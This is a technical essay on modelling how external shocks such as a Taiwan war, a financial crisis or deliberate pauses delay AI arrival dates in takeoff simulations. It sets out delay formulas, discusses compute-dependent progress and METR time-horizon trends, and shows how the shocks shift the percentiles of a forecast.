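| Shock | Rate per year | Basis for the rate | Length of the shortage or halt | Basis for the length | Delay to frontier AI |
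|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Taiwan's chips | 2% until January 2028, then 5% | Guessed, from published odds | 3 years (range 1 to 10) | Guessed | 1.5 to 3 years in the central case |
| Financial crisis or collapse in AI investment | 4% (range 0.8% to 14%) | Measured, from two events | 1 to 3 years | Measured, from chip sales | 0.5 to 1.5 years |
| Severe energy or materials cut-off, apart from a Taiwan war | 1% to 2% | Guessed, consistent with no events in 39 years | Several months | Guessed | 0 to 0.5 years |
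| Deliberate pause | 1% before takeoff, 10% during it | Guessed | 0.5 to 3 years | Measured, from other technologies | Up to the full length of the pause |

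## Entering a shock into the simulation as a pause, a loss, a slowdown or a restart

Suppose a war closes Taiwan's chip factories for three years. To work out how far this moves an arrival date in the simulation, the modeler has to decide whether the closure stops all progress, shrinks the stock of chips, or slows the growth of effective compute while researchers go on improving algorithms. Each choice gives a different delay, sometimes by years.

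A detailed simulation has many places to enter a shock. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each turns capital, labor and effective compute into output, given how much of the work AI can do. That output helps determine the amount of capital, compute and automation in the next time step. A modeler with the code can remove half the capital or half the chips in one step and run the simulation forward to see the effects. Someone with only a list of arrival dates needs a formula for the delay instead, and the right formula depends on the kind of damage.

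### Pauses and slowdowns

In a pause, every input to AI progress stops for d years and then continues from where it was, so the arrival date becomes d years later. This result holds for any pattern of growth, because the remaining time R stays constant during the stop. The three-year stops in the worked example are pauses. A true pause requires chip production, spending and research all to stop, and researchers can't save up ideas to use afterwards.

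Most shocks hold back some inputs and spare others. If progress falls to a share s of its normal speed for h years, the run gets through only s × h years' worth of normal progress in that time:

delay = (1 − s) × h

The three-year stop in chip growth delays progress by only a year and a half because algorithms keep improving, so it is a slowdown with an s of 0.5.

A slowdown delays a run less when the run is almost finished. Run A has half a year left at year 1. If a three-year shock halves the speed of progress at that moment, the remaining half year of progress takes a full year. The run therefore finishes six months late, before the last two years of the slowdown. In general, if a run has R years left at normal speed and a shock cuts its speed to a fraction s of normal for h years, the delay is R × (1 − s)/s whenever R is less than s × h.

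The share s is easy to misjudge when the shock hits spending. The company whose chip purchases fell by half for two years lost a year and a half of growth in computing power, so its s was 0.25, not 0.5. To stay on trend, it needed to buy far more chips each year than the year before, so half of the old amount was much less than half of what it needed.

### Losses

In a loss, the shock removes part of the effective compute at once, and growth then continues at its old rate g. Dividing effective compute by k takes the run back to the level it had ln(k)/g years earlier, and it has to cover that stretch again:

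delay = ln(k) / g

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, g is ln(10), or 2.3, and losing half of it causes a delay of 0.30 years, about 3.6 months. Losing 90% causes a delay of one year, and losing 99% a delay of two. These delays are small for such large losses because growth is so fast. At half an order of magnitude a year, the pace Davidson estimated for human researchers and investors alone, each delay doubles.

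The growth rate doesn't stay constant in a takeoff, though. It rises as AI takes over more of the research, so a loss also returns the run to a stage at which progress was slower. The simplest equation with this property is

dx/dt = x^(1+φ)

where x is the level of effective compute, in suitable units, and φ (phi) measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. At φ = 0, growth is exponential. For a positive φ, it is easier to follow x^(−φ) than x. This quantity falls at the constant rate φ, and x becomes infinite when it reaches zero, so the remaining time is

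R = x^(−φ) / φ

Dividing x by k multiplies x^(−φ) by k^φ. The remaining time grows by the same factor, which gives

delay = (k^φ − 1) × R

With φ = 0.5, losing half the effective compute multiplies the remaining time by the square root of two, or 1.41. The delay is 4.1 years when ten years remain and five months when one year remains.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation can describe only the period before some limit takes effect. The delay formula is still exact for a finite milestone, provided that R is the time to the infinite point, not to the milestone.

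The delay shrinks toward the end because growth is much faster by then. At φ = 0.5, the growth rate with R years to go is 2/R, so effective compute grows about 22% a year with ten years to go and more than sevenfold a year with one year to go. At those two rates, the formula for steady growth gives delays of 3.5 years and 4.2 months. The true delays are about 20% longer because the shock returns the simulation to a stage where growth is slower.

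Nobody has measured φ. A value of 0.5 means each doubling of x takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. This is close to the 0.7 that marked an explosive takeoff in the AI Futures Project's analysis, although the project counted doublings of AI's research speedup rather than effective compute. At φ = 1, losing half of x would double the remaining time. The formulas for pauses and slowdowns don't change with φ, as long as the shock slows the whole process equally.

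### Restarts

Some shocks destroy unfinished work. Mathematicians have studied this problem mainly for computers that crash mid-job. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three ways to recover from a crash. The system can resume the job where it stopped, replace it with a different job, or restart it from the beginning. Its example of a restart is a dropped customer service call, after which the caller has to explain everything again to a new agent.

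The average cost of restarts takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a task needs t uninterrupted years and shocks arrive at rate λ. An attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λt), so finishing takes e^(λt) attempts on average. Each attempt ends either with a shock or with success, and lasts (1 − e^(−λt))/λ years on average. Multiplying the two gives

mean total time = (e^(λt) − 1) / λ

*Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (Sodre, 2018) proves a more general formula for tasks of random length. It reduces to this one when the length is fixed and the shock rate is constant.

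If shocks arrive at a rate of 5% a year and each one restarts the task, a two-year task takes 2.1 years on average and a twenty-year task takes 34. The longer task is ten times as long but loses more than a hundred times as much time, because it is more likely to suffer a shock and has more work to lose. The formula leaves out repair time. If every shock also stops work for three years, the short task takes another 0.3 years on average and the long one another 5.2 years.

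Saving work along the way, which computer scientists call checkpointing, removes most of this delay. After a crash, the job continues from the last saved point. A twenty-year task made up of ten two-year stages, each safe once complete, takes 21 years on average instead of 34.

Restarts can also give a forecast a heavy right tail, meaning that the chance of an extremely long total time falls more slowly than any exponential. Asmussen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever task length has no upper limit. Sodre considers the case in which task lengths and the gaps between failures both follow exponential distributions. If shocks come every twenty years on average, tasks that would average ten years without interruption take an average of twenty, and tasks that would average nineteen take 380. For tasks that would average twenty years or more, the expected completion time is infinite.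 In the ten-year case, the chance of taking longer than x years falls roughly as 1/x². The variance is then infinite, and the average of a few thousand simulated runs can change a lot from one batch to the next, so a modeler who includes restarts should report medians.

A rising shock rate can be worse still, because a task that keeps restarting may then never finish, even if the rate rises slowly. According to *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* (2015), a task of length t is no longer certain to finish once the failure rate grows faster than 1/t times the logarithm of elapsed time.

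AI development as a whole is very unlikely to restart in this way, because companies and universities around the world hold copies of the papers, the code and many trained models. Restarts suit smaller tasks within a simulation run. Even if a laboratory saved no copies during a three-month training run, shocks at a rate of 5% a year would delay it by less than a day on average. At the same rate, a factory that takes four years to build would be delayed by about five months on average if each shock destroyed the unfinished building. The main exception is know-how that exists only in people's heads. If TSMC's engineers scattered, their successors might have to repeat years of trial and error.

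### One shock in five runs

The table below shows the delay, in years, that a single shock at year 1 causes in each of the five runs of the worked example. The rows differ only in how the shock affects the simulation.

| Effect of the shock | Run A (0.5 years left) | Run B (2 years left) | Run C (5 years left) | Run D (11 years left) | Run E (23 years left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops all progress for 3 years | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
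| Halves the speed of progress for 3 years | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Halves effective compute, with steady tenfold growth a year | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Halves effective compute, with self-accelerating growth (φ = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| Sends the work back to the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Losing half the effective compute delays run E by either under four months or nine and a half years, depending on the growth equation. The lower figure is probably too low, since effective compute is unlikely to be growing tenfold a year in a run with 23 years still to go. The delay from a restart looks small only because the shock comes so early, and a restart in year 20 of run E would add twenty years.

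### Which case fits which event

Destroyed chips are a loss, but they usually cause a shorter delay than the formula implies. Suppose a company has 2.6 units of computing power, growing 2.6-fold a year. Over the next year it would buy about 4.2 units and end up with 6.8. If a fire destroys half of its current stock, its computing power is immediately 8.7 months behind. But if the factories still work and the 4.2 units still arrive, it has 5.5 units a year later and is only 2.7 months behind. After another year, the gap is about a month. The full delay of ln(k)/g applies if the company can no longer afford those purchases, for instance because it earned the money with the chips it lost.

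Losing chip factories doesn't reduce effective compute on the first day, because the chips already in data centers keep working, but the damage grows from then on. The shock therefore enters the simulation as a slowdown for as long as chip production is down, possibly with a loss as well. If production restarts at half its old level and then grows at its old rate, the stock of chips ends up at half of what it would have been, which adds 3.6 months at tenfold growth per year. Chips that wear out without being replaced add a little more. If a tenth of the stock failed each year, a three-year stop in production would add about seven more weeks.

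Frozen funding is also a slowdown. When the company halved its purchases, its computing power grew only a quarter as fast. If algorithms supply half of the growth in effective compute and keep improving at the same pace, s is 0.625 for the two years, and the delay is nine months. The delay would be longer if the company also dismissed researchers.

A ban on large training runs often delays models by less than its own length, so it doesn't act as a pause. Suppose a two-year ban stops only the training runs, while companies keep buying chips and testing ideas on small models, building up an overhang of both. A model that was due after one year comes out soon after the ban ends, about a year late. A model that was due after five years may not be late at all, because by then the company has as many chips and ideas as it would have had without the ban. The ban delays everything by its full length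 only if it also covers research and chip production, or if investors stop paying for chips that nobody is allowed to use.

The delay from lost factories and frozen funding depends mostly on s, which depends on how well algorithms keep improving when researchers get few new chips.

### A model in which algorithms depend on chips

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ask what would happen to AI's abilities if AI companies could not keep increasing their computing power as fast as they have in recent years. They assume that algorithms can't keep improving as fast without more chips.

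They measure ability by task length, as the AI Futures Project originally did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the time horizon and defines it for a given success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take an expert two hours. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, since AI is more reliable on shorter tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months.

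The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute C and the quality of algorithms A. The second describes how algorithms improve:

Y = F(A × C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^θ

E is the computing power that a company spends on experiments, θ sets how much it helps, and β again represents ideas getting harder to find. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at θ/β times the growth rate of E. Algorithms can therefore improve at a steady rate only while the computing power for experiments keeps growing. Because time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research computing power, so if one halves, the other does too.

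The second equation includes no researchers, human or artificial, which rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model holds only while computing power is the bottleneck. They also tried adding human researchers, but not AI systems that do the same work. In that version, if the growth of computing power halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

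The same equations give a value of s for lost factories. Assume for simplicity that θ and β both equal 1 and that chips and algorithms each improve 3.5-fold a year. If the stock of chips then stays constant for three years, algorithms improve about 4.8-fold instead of 43-fold. The run ends those three years 2.4 years behind, so s is about 0.2. It then falls further behind, even though the stock of chips is growing again. Researchers have already found most of the improvements that the old stock could support, so algorithms improve slowly until the chips catch up, and the delay approaches the full three years. If chips limit research this strongly, a stop in chip production delays the run almost as much as a complete pause.

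### The Llama and Qwen test

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model's link between training compute and time horizon on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms, so differences within a family come mostly from training compute. If the model is right, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should rise along a straight line, with the same slope for both families.

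A single slope fit the data roughly, explaining 91% of the variation within the groups across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the largest. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The estimated slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon a little less than three times as long.

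This is decent evidence for the first equation over the range of the data. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive, since it comes from only two families and they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. Another reason for caution is that Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models of Llama 3.1's generation had horizons of minutes, so part of the test may fall within the easier range.

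The test also doesn't cover the second equation. Algorithms don't change within a family, so the data can't show whether better algorithms need more chips. The length of the delay after a chip shock depends mainly on this untested half of the model.

### Why later milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing power up to 2030, which *The Information* had reported. On these projections, computing power stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly, which also slows the growth of the time horizon. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

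The slowdown in this forecast never ends, so the delay it causes has no fixed limit. Once growth has fallen to a share s of its old rate, each year of progress at the old rate takes 1/s years. If s were a quarter, a milestone one year away when growth slowed would come three years late, and a milestone two years away would come six years late. AI reaches one-month tasks at 50% reliability before it reaches them at 80%, so less progress toward the 50% milestone remains when the slowdown begins, and that milestone is delayed less.

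The straight-line assumption affects this forecast too. When Whitfill and colleagues let the line curve, which fits their data slightly better, each further gain in time horizon needs more computing power than the last. One-week tasks at 50% reliability then arrive seven years late instead of two. They therefore regard their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns to computing power are diminishing. They also published a web tool that converts any path of computing power into a path of time horizons, so a modeler could enter a three-year stop in chip growth and see the resulting delay.

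### The forecast after a year of faster progress

AI's time horizon grew much faster in 2026 than the old trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the old trend would lead to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In November, METR published new measurements with longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Based on these measurements, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working month is about two doublings longer, so at that pace AI would reach it around the middle of 2027, rather than in 2029 or 2033.

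The uncertainty in the horizons is too small to close this gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more allowance for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that shifts a date by only about four months.

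This evidence tests the proportional rule, but not what a slowdown in computing power would do, because the slowdown in OpenAI's projections had not yet begun. The time horizon's growth rate almost doubled, so by the rule, the growth rate of computing power should have almost doubled too. A company whose computing power had been growing fourfold a year would have needed roughly fifteenfold growth a year. Something else seems to have caused most of the acceleration. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent speedup at Anthropic. The second equation doesn't include AI labor as an input. The public can't check METR's guess very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

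AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion, since chips may become the bottleneck again once AI has taken over the work that doesn't need them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounds instead, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A stop in chip production would then hardly matter, because the run would end before the shortage had much effect. Even suddenly losing half the effective compute would set the run back only about five months at φ = 0.5.

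A modeler can use different rules for different runs. In runs that end in 2027 or 2028, AI has probably sped up its own development a great deal, so the formula for self-accelerating growth fits best. In runs that are still going in 2035, this acceleration must have faded, and a shortage of chips for experiments is one of the likelier reasons. The rule of Whitfill and colleagues is more believable in those runs, so a three-year loss of chip production should delay them by closer to three years than to one and a half.

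## How delays change the distribution of arrival dates

A modeler can use a short loop to add shocks to the output of any takeoff model. The loop needs a list of baseline runs, a shock rate λ and a rule for the delay each shock causes.

1. Draw a baseline run. Its remaining time R starts out equal to its baseline arrival date, written T₀.
2. Draw the time until the next shock. At a constant rate this is −ln(u)/λ, where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
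3. If the run would finish before that shock, record its arrival date and go to step 5.
4. If not, move the clock forward to the shock and reduce R by the same amount. Then draw a delay, add it to the clock and go back to step 2.
5. Start again with a new baseline run. After several thousand, sort the recorded dates.

In the worked example, λ is 0.05 and every delay is three years. Suppose the computer draws run D, which would end at year 12, and the first random number is 0.70. The formula gives 7.1 years, so a shock stops the run at year 7.1, with 4.9 years left. Progress resumes at year 10.1. The second number, 0.81, puts another shock 4.2 years after that, when the run has eight months left. The third number, 0.45, gives a gap of 16 years, so the run finishes before the next shock, at year 18, six years late.

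For a loss or a slowdown, the modeler calculates the delay in step 4 from the value of R at that moment.

### Early runs mostly escape

A run that would end at T₀ without shocks has probability e^(−λT₀) of finishing undisturbed. This is the earlier formula for getting through T years without a war, with the run's length in place of T. At a risk of 5% a year, the probability is 93% for run A and only 30% for run E, because run E is sixteen times as long.

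This puts a limit on how much damage shocks can do to the early part of a forecast. Take all the baseline runs that arrive by some date t. Each of them escapes with probability e^(−λT₀), which is at least e^(−λt), because T₀ is no later than t. A run that escapes still arrives on its old date. Therefore:

chance of arrival by t, with shocks ≥ e^(−λt) × chance of arrival by t, without shocks

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the delay, so it is the same for a three-week port strike and for a catastrophe that ends AI research forever. The argument assumes that shocks occur at the same rate in fast and slow runs.

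The bound is tight for near dates. At a rate of 5% a year, shocks can remove at most 9.5% of the probability that AI arrives within two years, so a 20% chance can't fall below 18.1%. Possible wars and crashes could halve that chance only if the shock rate were at least 35% a year. The bound is nearly useless for distant dates, because a run can suffer a shock and still arrive in time. By year 24 it guarantees that only 30% of the baseline probability remains, while in the example 86% does.

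### The average delay and its spread

During T₀ years of progress, a run meets λT₀ shocks on average. If the mean delay is m, those shocks add λT₀m years, which gives:

mean arrival date = T₀ × (1 + λm)

In the example, 1 + λm is 1.15, so shocks lengthen each run's time to arrival by 15% on average. The average delay is under three months for run A and 3.6 years for run E. Since the factor is the same for every run, the mean time to arrival across the whole forecast also rises by 15%. If new shocks could also begin during a stop, and each added its full three years, the factor would be 1/(1 − λm), or 1.18.

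For the spread, cut the run into slices of a day. A shock strikes in each slice with a tiny probability, λ times the length of the slice. Over so short a slice, the variance of the delay is practically the same as the average squared delay, and because the slices are independent, their variances add up:

variance of the added delay = λT₀ × mean squared delay

| Run | Baseline arrival | Chance of no shock | Mean delay | Standard deviation of the delay |
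|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | year 1.5 | 93% | 0.2 years | 0.8 years |
| B | year 3 | 86% | 0.5 years | 1.2 years |
| C | year 6 | 74% | 0.9 years | 1.6 years |
| D | year 12 | 55% | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| E | year 24 | 30% | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |

The variance of the arrival dates depends on the square of the delay, so rare long shocks spread the dates out more than frequent short ones. *Lecture Notes 4AB00*, from a course at Eindhoven University of Technology, shows the same effect in two factory machines that sometimes break down in the middle of a job. Each is out of order a quarter of the time. The first runs for about twelve hours between breakdowns and then takes four hours to repair. The second runs for about two hours and takes 38 minutes to repair. A fifteen-minute job takes twenty minutes on average on either machine, but the standard deviation is 50 minutes on the first and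 20 minutes on the second.

The same thing happens to AI forecasts when a nine-year stop every sixty years replaces a three-year stop every twenty. The product λm is still 0.15, so the mean delay of every run is unchanged. Run D now has an 82% chance of avoiding a stop, up from 55%, but it loses at least nine years if one occurs. Across all five runs, the chance of arrival after year 24 falls from 14% to 7%, while the chance of arrival after year 30 rises from 2.4% to 6.6%. A forecaster who has estimated only the average number of years lost to shocks can therefore work out the new mean arrival date, but not the chance of a very late arrival.

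These formulas don't apply to restarts, for which, as Asmussen and colleagues show, even the mean can be infinite.

### The five runs with shocks added

The new distribution can be calculated exactly because there are only five runs and the delay is fixed. Only run A can arrive by year 2, and only if no shock hits it, which has a 93% chance. The overall chance of arrival by year 2 is a fifth of that, or 18.6%. Runs A and B will almost certainly arrive by year 12, since each would need at least four shocks to miss that date. Run C would need three, which has a 0.4% chance. Run D arrives by then only if no shock hits it, and run E cannot. Averaging the five runs' chances gives a 71% chance of arrival by year 12.

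| | Without shocks | With shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by year 2 | 20% | 18.6% |
| Arrival by year 6 | 60% | 55% |
| Arrival by year 12 | 80% | 71% |
| Arrival by year 24 | 100% | 86% |
| Mean | year 9.3 | year 10.7 |
| Median | year 6 | year 6 |
| 90th percentile | year 24 | year 27 |

The 14% chance of arrival after year 24 comes almost entirely from run E, which has a 70% chance of at least one shock.

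Delays in this example come in multiples of three years, so no individual future has the average delay of 1.4 years. In 68% of the simulated futures, no shock strikes before AI arrives and the date doesn't change. In the other 32%, AI arrives 4.3 years later on average. These two cases are worth reporting separately, because an official preparing for a Taiwan crisis can use "4.3 years later if a shock strikes" more easily than "1.4 years later on average". In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that planners use AI forecasts the way defense planners use scenarios, and ask how timelines would change under particular conditions.

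However, comparing finished runs that had shocks with those that had none overstates the delay shocks cause. Runs with shocks arrive at year 19.3 on average and runs without them at year 6.6, but shocks caused only 4.3 years of this 12.7-year gap. The rest arises because slow runs have more time to experience a shock, so the group with shocks consists mostly of runs that would have been late anyway. To measure the effect of shocks, the modeler has to compare each run with its own baseline date.

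### Mean, median and 90th percentile

The median stays at year 6 partly because there are only five runs. A fifth of the baseline probability is at exactly year 6, and the median can't move until the chance of arrival by that year drops below 50%, but it drops only to 55%.

A smooth distribution doesn't have this problem. A lognormal curve (one whose logarithm follows the usual bell curve) with a median of six years and a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm has roughly the same shape as the five runs. With the same shocks, it changes as follows:

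| | Without shocks | With shocks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | year 1.66 | year 1.72 | 3 weeks |
| Median | year 6.0 | year 6.9 | 10 months |
| Mean | year 9.9 | year 11.4 | 1.5 years |
| 90th percentile | year 21.6 | year 25.1 | 3.5 years |

Delays push the median later by a fraction of about λm, or 15%, and the 90th percentile by slightly more. The 10th percentile moves by only 3%. Shocks rarely hit very early runs. A run that is hit drops out of the early group, and the runs that replace it had baseline dates only a few weeks later.

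The mean is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on the latest runs. In the five-run example, run E accounts for just over half of the increase in the mean. Ending the simulation at year 20 and excluding unfinished runs would make the increase much smaller, and could even turn it into a decrease, because the average would omit the slowest runs.

The most useful summary gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles with and without shocks, plus the chance of arrival after some date that matters to the reader. The median alone can mislead, as the philosopher Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* using Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median was 2030, then four years away. Most people would take "four years" to mean something like three to five, but the forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a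 10% chance that it would take more than 25. Shocks make the median more misleading because they extend the late part of the range but barely change the median.

### One year left or twelve

How much delaying shocks matter depends mostly on how soon the forecaster expects AI to arrive. The table applies a shock rate of 3% a year, close to the superforecasters' median for a conflict over Taiwan, to several current or recent forecasts. These forecasts use different milestones, so they don't all predict the same event.

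| View | Milestone | Time left | Chance of a shock first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, likely in 2027 | about 1 year | 3% |
| Mowshowitz | Something close to that by the end of 2028, or else a surprise | about 2 years | 6% |
| Ord | Transformative AI, median 2038 | about 12 years | 30% |
| Expert survey in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task, median 2047 | about 20 years | 45% |

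Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The last row is based on a 2023 survey, so it is the oldest of the four.

Under Lifland and colleagues' forecast, the possibility of a war over Taiwan barely changes the average arrival date. If each shock stopped progress for three years, the average delay would be about one month, compared with thirteen months if arrival were otherwise twelve years away. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* similarly argues that ignoring a war unrelated to AI was reasonable when many forecasters expected takeoff around 2027, but less so once some of them had moved their dates into the 2030s. The most aggressive forecasts have since moved back to 2027, so ignoring such a war is reasonable again under those forecasts.

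Shocks also include deliberate pauses in AI development. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to stop frontier development and an international agreement to follow, but they assume in their forecast that neither happens. Mowshowitz notes that timelines lengthen if companies or governments agree to slow down. At the guessed rate of 10% a year for a pause during takeoff, plus 3% for a war, the chance of some shock within the year is 12%, which is still small but four times the figure for war alone.

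The time left also depends on which milestone counts as the end of takeoff. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence from Anthropic concerns only the automation of AI research. It doesn't show that an AI researcher better than any human would quickly lead to AI that matches top experts at everything else. People with long timelines often think collecting data in other fields would delay this second step. Tadepalli finds that plausible but takes no firm position. Suppose the superhuman researcher arrives after one year and the second step takes five more. A forecaster who completely agrees with Lifland and colleagues about the first milestone would then put the chance of a shock before the end of takeoff at 16%, compared with 3% if takeoff ended at that milestone.

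Using the median as the time left also understates the chance of a shock when the forecast is very broad. Ord's 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. At 3% a year, the chance of a shock is 9% over three years and 95% over a hundred. Weighting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at 30%, 40% and 30%, a common shortcut for skewed forecasts, puts the overall chance of a shock before transformative AI above 40%, compared with 30% at the median. Ord similarly argues that if transformative AI comes in 2028, most of today's broad conditions will probably still hold, but by 2035 an AI bubble may have burst, other companies may lead the field, and China may have invaded Taiwan.

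### When the early dates move too

Early runs avoid delay because a shock has little time to begin, but a shock that has already begun delays them all. Suppose a stop is in progress at year 0 and has two years to go. Every run in the example then slips by two years before the ordinary risk of further shocks starts. The chance of arrival by year 2 falls from 20% to zero, and the median moves from year 6 to year 8. The bound doesn't apply because it covers only shocks that start after the forecast date. Before adding an ongoing shock, the modeler should check whether the baseline already includes it, as it might if the forecaster extrapolated from the last few months of data.

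A danger that is concentrated in the near future has a similar but weaker effect. The sum of the yearly rates up to T₀ again takes the place of λT₀. Let the rate be 15% a year for the next two years and zero afterwards, with stops of three years as before. Run A has a 20% chance of a shock. Every other run has a 26% chance, however long it lasts, so run E is no more exposed than run B. Compared with a steady 5% a year, the early dates suffer more and the late ones less:

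| | No shocks | Steady 5% a year | 15% a year for two years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by year 2 | 20% | 18.6% | 16.0% |
| Arrival by year 12 | 80% | 71% | 75% |
| Arrival after year 24 | 0% | 14% | 5% |

Opinion has changed on whether the risk over Taiwan looks like this. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quoted betting odds of 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, though it judged the 22% a bit high. Converted to rates, these odds put more than half of the pre-2030 risk before 2028. Later evidence suggests that the risk is instead higher in later years, at something like 2% a year until January 2028 and 5% a year after that. On this schedule, a run with one year left has a 2% chance of losing Taiwan's chips first, and a run with twelve years left has a 43% chance. Moving the risk later therefore widens the gap between short and long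 forecasts.

A small change to step 2 lets the simulation handle such a schedule. The modeler draws −ln(u) without dividing by λ, and the shock strikes when the yearly rates, added up over time, reach that number. The rates should follow the calendar, because events such as an election in Taiwan happen on schedule even if AI progress has stopped. An early stop can then delay the rest of a run's progress until after a dangerous period, or push it into one.

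Simulation is often the only practical method once rates vary. In *Sequencing, task failures, and capacity*, Zhu, Paul and Aytug (2025) study jobs on a machine whose breakdown rate changes over time, where each breakdown forces the current job to start over. The restart formula for a constant rate no longer holds, and except in special cases they have to use upper and lower bounds. They also show that job order begins to matter. If the breakdown rate rises fast enough, doing the longest jobs first is best, while interruptions are still rare.

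### Runs that never arrive

Some shocks might end AI development for good, such as a permanent worldwide ban or a collapse of industrial civilization that is never reversed. In the simulation, such a shock ends the run without an arrival date.

The chance that a run ever arrives is then its chance of escape. *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe* (2026) uses discrete time steps. If s is the chance of getting through one step without a catastrophe, the chance that a task finishes at step t with no earlier catastrophe is s^t times its baseline chance of finishing then. Adding these products over all t gives the chance that a given attempt succeeds. In that paper, a catastrophe sends the task back to the start. If the task can't be restarted, the same sum is the share of runs that ever arrive.

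If every shock in the worked example were final, 32% of the runs would never arrive. But a rate of 5% a year is far too high for final shocks. A rate of 0.5% may be a better illustration, though it is still a guess, and at that rate 4.5% of the runs never arrive. When the rate is low, the share of runs that never arrive is roughly the rate times the average baseline date, here 0.005 × 9.3. Final shocks therefore also barely affect a forecast of one year.

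Final shocks make some common statistics misleading. With final shocks at 5% a year, the runs that still arrive do so in year 6.6 on average, compared with year 9.3 in the baseline. The average falls because late runs are more likely to be stopped before they arrive, which removes them from the average, and not because any run speeds up. Davidson's takeoff durations exclude runs that don't reach full automation by 2100, so adding final shocks to a model that reports its results this way would make AI appear to come sooner.

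The modeler can avoid this by counting every run, including those in which AI never arrives. The median is then the date by which AI has arrived in half of all runs. In the example it is still year 6, but only barely, because AI has arrived in 50.6% of runs by then. There is no 90th percentile, since AI ever arrives in only 68% of runs, and the mean is infinite. The modeler can always report the chance that AI has arrived by 2030, 2040 and 2060, and the chance that it never arrives.

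### How many runs the tail needs

A simulated probability varies slightly with the random numbers used. If the true probability is p and the simulation has n runs, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a 1% tail and 10,000 runs, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. With 1,000 runs, only about ten land in that tail and the standard error is 0.3 points, almost a third of the probability being estimated.

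As a rule of thumb, the relative error in a tail's estimated probability is one divided by the square root of the number of runs in the tail, so a hundred tail runs give an error of about 10%. If the tail has a probability of 0.1%, getting a hundred runs in it takes about 100,000 runs in total. The dates of late percentiles are also noisy, because few runs end in any one year that far out. For the lognormal curve, the 90th percentile date from 10,000 runs has a standard error of about five months.

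Small changes in the chance of early arrival are just as easy to miss. Shocks cut 1.4 percentage points from the chance of arrival by year 2. If the modeler compares two separate sets of 10,000 runs, one with shocks and one without, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 points, so the effect may be hard to see. Adding the shocks to the same baseline runs reduces the error to 0.12 points, because each run is compared with the same run without shocks. For simple stops of fixed length, the modeler can also calculate the probability of zero, one or two shocks for each baseline run, as with the five runs above. This removes the random variation due to the shocks, but not the variation due to the baseline runs.

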